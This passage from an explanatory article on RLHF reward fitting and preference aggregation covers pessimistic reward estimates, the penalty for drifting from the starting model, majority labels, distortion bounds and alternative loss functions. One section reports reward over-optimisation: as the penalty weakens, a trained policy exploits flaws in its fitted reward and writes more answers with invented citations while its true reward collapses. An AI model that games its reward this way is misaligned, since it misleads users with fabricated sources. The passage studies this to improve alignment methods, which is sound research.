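The example is extreme because the number of votes about citations stays at one as the dataset grows. If 1% of the votes were about citations, a dataset of 100,000 would contain 1,000 of them, and the fit would almost certainly get the sign right. The policy's accuracy therefore depends on how many votes bear on each quality it can change, and the total can be misleading. A language model can change so many qualities of a text that some probably have very few votes in any dataset.

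### Discounting what the votes do not cover

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to be pessimistic about poorly covered responses. Their method keeps every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the votes, and scores each policy by the lowest reward that any of those weights would give it. It then picks the policy with the highest score. For a single response, this amounts to

score = fitted reward − uncertainty about that reward.

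Both terms are relative to a reference response, because votes determine only differences in reward.

Suppose the plain answer is the reference. One vote gives very little information about the value of a citation, so both answers with an invented citation get low scores whichever way that vote went. The uncertainty about summaries shrinks as votes accumulate, and with a 95% margin of error, about 1,500 votes are enough to show that a summary helps. Until then the policy may write the plain answer, which lowers its reward by only 0.1. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of votes.

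This guarantee depends on the reference. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data, which in this example belong to the answer with an invented citation and no summary. Removing the citation from that answer is the uncertain step. Pessimism discourages all untested changes, including improvements, so the pessimistic policy would keep the citation and add a summary, even if the single vote had been correct.

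### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Computing the pessimistic score exactly is impractical for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues see the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model as a rough substitute, since it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text that people compared. Liu, Shi and Sun also describe the penalty as a guard against policies that exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

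However, the penalty applies to every change, whether or not the votes support it. Suppose the starting model invents a citation in one answer out of a million and adds a summary to half its answers. Training on the fitted rewards after the unlucky vote would ideally produce these policies:

| Penalty weight | Answers with an invented citation | Average fitted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
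| Starting model | 0.0001% | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.0004% | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| 0.2 | 0.09% | 0.063 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.69 | −0.38 |
| 0.05 | Almost 100% | 1.45 | −0.91 |

As the penalty weakens, the true reward rises slightly and then collapses, while the fitted reward keeps growing. In 2022, Gao and co-authors observed a similar rise and fall, called reward over-optimisation, during policy training. Zhu and colleagues treat this observation as evidence that maximising a fitted reward also fails in practice. But we can't tell the cause from the pattern alone, since a wrong model of choice could also lead the policy towards bad answers.

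New comparisons can fix a lack of coverage if engineers choose them well. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pairs that differ in the ways past votes cover least. In the example, engineers would ask about citations again, and a few dozen votes would probably correct the mistake.

### When the fit respects the majority

Better coverage can't correct a wrong model of choice. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works well even though its reward model fails most voting axioms. Their explanation is that developers usually collect only one vote per pair.

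If every pair of responses has exactly one vote, the fit provably ranks a response first whenever it beats all the others. If one ranking agrees with every vote, the fit also returns that ranking. This is again because expected wins match actual wins. With one vote per pair, a response's wins equal the number of other responses it beat, so the Borda count and the Copeland rule give the same order.

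But this "majority" is a single voter. In the 60/40 population, where 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, a majority prefers A to each rival. Suppose a different random person votes on each pair:

| Result of the three votes | Probability | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B and C | 36% | A is first |
| B beats A and C | 40% | B is first |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 24% | All three are equal |

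The fit ranks A first only 36% of the time. It agrees with the recorded votes, as the theorem requires, but those votes often differ from what most of the population wants. The theorem also assumes that each response has its own reward. A network that pools votes over many similar prompts is pulled back towards the vote shares, so its ranking is closer to the Borda order. The result is thus weak evidence that RLHF follows majority preferences, and it doesn't explain why people like the trained policies.

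Xiao and colleagues recommend training on majority labels when several people judge each pair. They prove that if everyone's full ranking is available and each response has its own reward, this method meets the Pareto condition and always ranks a Condorcet winner first. They acknowledge that the method needs many more labellers.

They also propose a standard for how often a policy should write each response. They divide people into groups whose preferences each fit a Bradley-Terry model, then average the groups' ideal distributions, weighted by group size. In the 60/40 population, the policy should write A 60% of the time, B 40% and C never. A policy trained with ordinary RLHF, using a penalty weight of 1 and a starting model that writes all three equally often, would write A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%, although nobody ranks C first.

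### How much average utility a policy can lose

A policy can follow the majority and still leave people badly off on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss by distortion, a term from social choice theory. Distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means people might get only half the average utility they could have had.

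In their setting, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person votes as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, with consistency β. The fit's only mistake is to assume that everyone has the same utilities. The bounds assume unlimited votes and depend on

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

| Method | Distortion if the policy can move freely | Distortion if it must stay near the starting model |
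|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one vote per person | At least D | At least D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | More than D, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

If a person chooses her least favourite response over her favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and D is about 2.34. Nash learning, which trains a policy to do well against its toughest opponent, is then guaranteed to achieve at least 43% of the best average utility. RLHF with no limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point is guaranteed only 18%.

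#### Why some loss is unavoidable

Votes understate strong preferences. With a β of 4.6, someone whose utilities for two responses differ by 0.1 votes for the better one 61% of the time. If the utilities differ by 1, that rises to 99%. The difference in utility is ten times as large, but the vote share is only about four times as far from 50%.

Suppose 19% of people have a utility of 1 for one special response and 0 for all the others. The remaining 81% have a utility of 0 for the special response and 0.1 for each of the others. The small group's strong preference and the large group's weak one cancel out, so every pair splits almost exactly 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the others, but the votes don't distinguish it, so a method could find it among many responses only by luck.

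The Nash policy keeps the loss to this unavoidable minimum. It wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Votes understate strong preferences relative to weak ones by a factor of at most D, so the Nash policy has at least 1/D of that highest average utility. Halpern and colleagues note that the same guarantee holds when a penalty replaces the fixed limit, but only against policies that stay at least as close to the starting model as the Nash policy does.

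#### How RLHF can do worse

The exponential result for RLHF combines a wrong model of choice with poor coverage. Here is a version with a β of 4.6 and three responses:

| Response | Utility for 96% of people | Utility for 4% of people | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |

Suppose almost every comparison includes C. A wins 4.6% of its votes against C, and B wins 4.9%, because the small group strongly prefers B. The fit therefore gives B a slightly higher reward than A, even though A would win 70% of votes against B.

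This error is harmless if the policy can write C, which has by far the highest reward. But suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often and almost never writes C. If the policy has to stay fairly close to that model, it can in practice choose only between A and B. RLHF then moves it towards B, and average utility falls from 0.13 to as little as 0.04, although 0.21 was possible. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the policy moves only part of the way and average utility falls to 0.10. Nash learning would compare A and B directly and favour A.

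Gölz and colleagues point out that their example needs the compared responses to differ greatly from what the starting model writes. In many RLHF projects, the starting model writes the compared responses. The worst case for RLHF under those conditions is an open question, and the known lower bound is the milder one from the setting without a limit. The exponential result is a good reason not to reuse old comparisons for a very different model, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF loses this much.

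The guarantees also weaken as people choose more consistently. As β grows, D grows roughly as β/2, because when people almost always choose the response they prefer, their votes don't show how strongly they prefer it.

### Changing only the pooling rule

The bounds describe the worst possible population. Researchers can see what happens in ordinary cases by pooling the same votes in different ways and comparing the results. In the earlier film experiment, unpenalised RLHF and Nash learning had almost the same win rate against random films.

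*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) changes only the loss function used to fit the reward. The new loss counts the votes that contradict the reward's ranking, regardless of the size of the reward gaps. In the 60/40 population, the order A, B, C agrees with 220 of 300 votes and B, A, C with 200, so the new loss puts A first, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit puts B first.

The new loss provably ranks responses by average utility if individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. The Bradley-Terry fit can be biased even under that condition. When the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution, the Bradley-Terry fit gives less weight to people whose votes are more predictable, and these may be the people who care most.

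Aouad and colleagues tested the two losses on votes from simulated people modelled on real users. The new loss reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%, and the angle between the fitted weights and the average person's weights from 63° to 41°. Since both losses used the same votes, this is good evidence that the loss function affects the reward, but it doesn't show how much a policy trained on that reward would improve.

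The new loss can't help when most votes are for the worse answer. In the earlier Pell Grant example, most users vote against mentioning the grant, so both loss functions would favour leaving it out.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured utility more directly. They used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people and simulated one comparison per person in the training set. They judged each policy, a set of probabilities for serving each coffee, by the ratings of people held back from training. Their own method learns separate probabilities for overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, and combines them for anyone in several groups.

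They also had the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing people of different ages, backgrounds and tastes. The table shows the distortion for the group that did worst under each policy, measured against the best single policy for that group.

| Policy | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Group-based method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
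| Brodkey and colleagues' method with one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In these runs, the simulated voters always chose the option they had rated higher, and the group-based method could choose which pairs to ask about. To rule out an advantage from better questions, the researchers also gave the methods identical votes, with a β of 4. In the coffee study, the worst group's distortion was 1.11 for the group-based method and 1.27 for Nash learning. Both were well below D, the theoretical worst case for a whole population, which is about 2.07 at that β.

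None of the policies came from a Bradley-Terry fit, so the results can't show whether RLHF would have done worse than Nash learning. They do show that a single policy for everyone can leave some groups worse off than no training. In the coffee study, both single policies raised average utility but lowered it for several groups, and the worst-off group did better when every coffee was served equally often. In the sky study, two of the six answers were wrong and few simulated people liked them, so even a single policy for everyone was much better than choosing at random.
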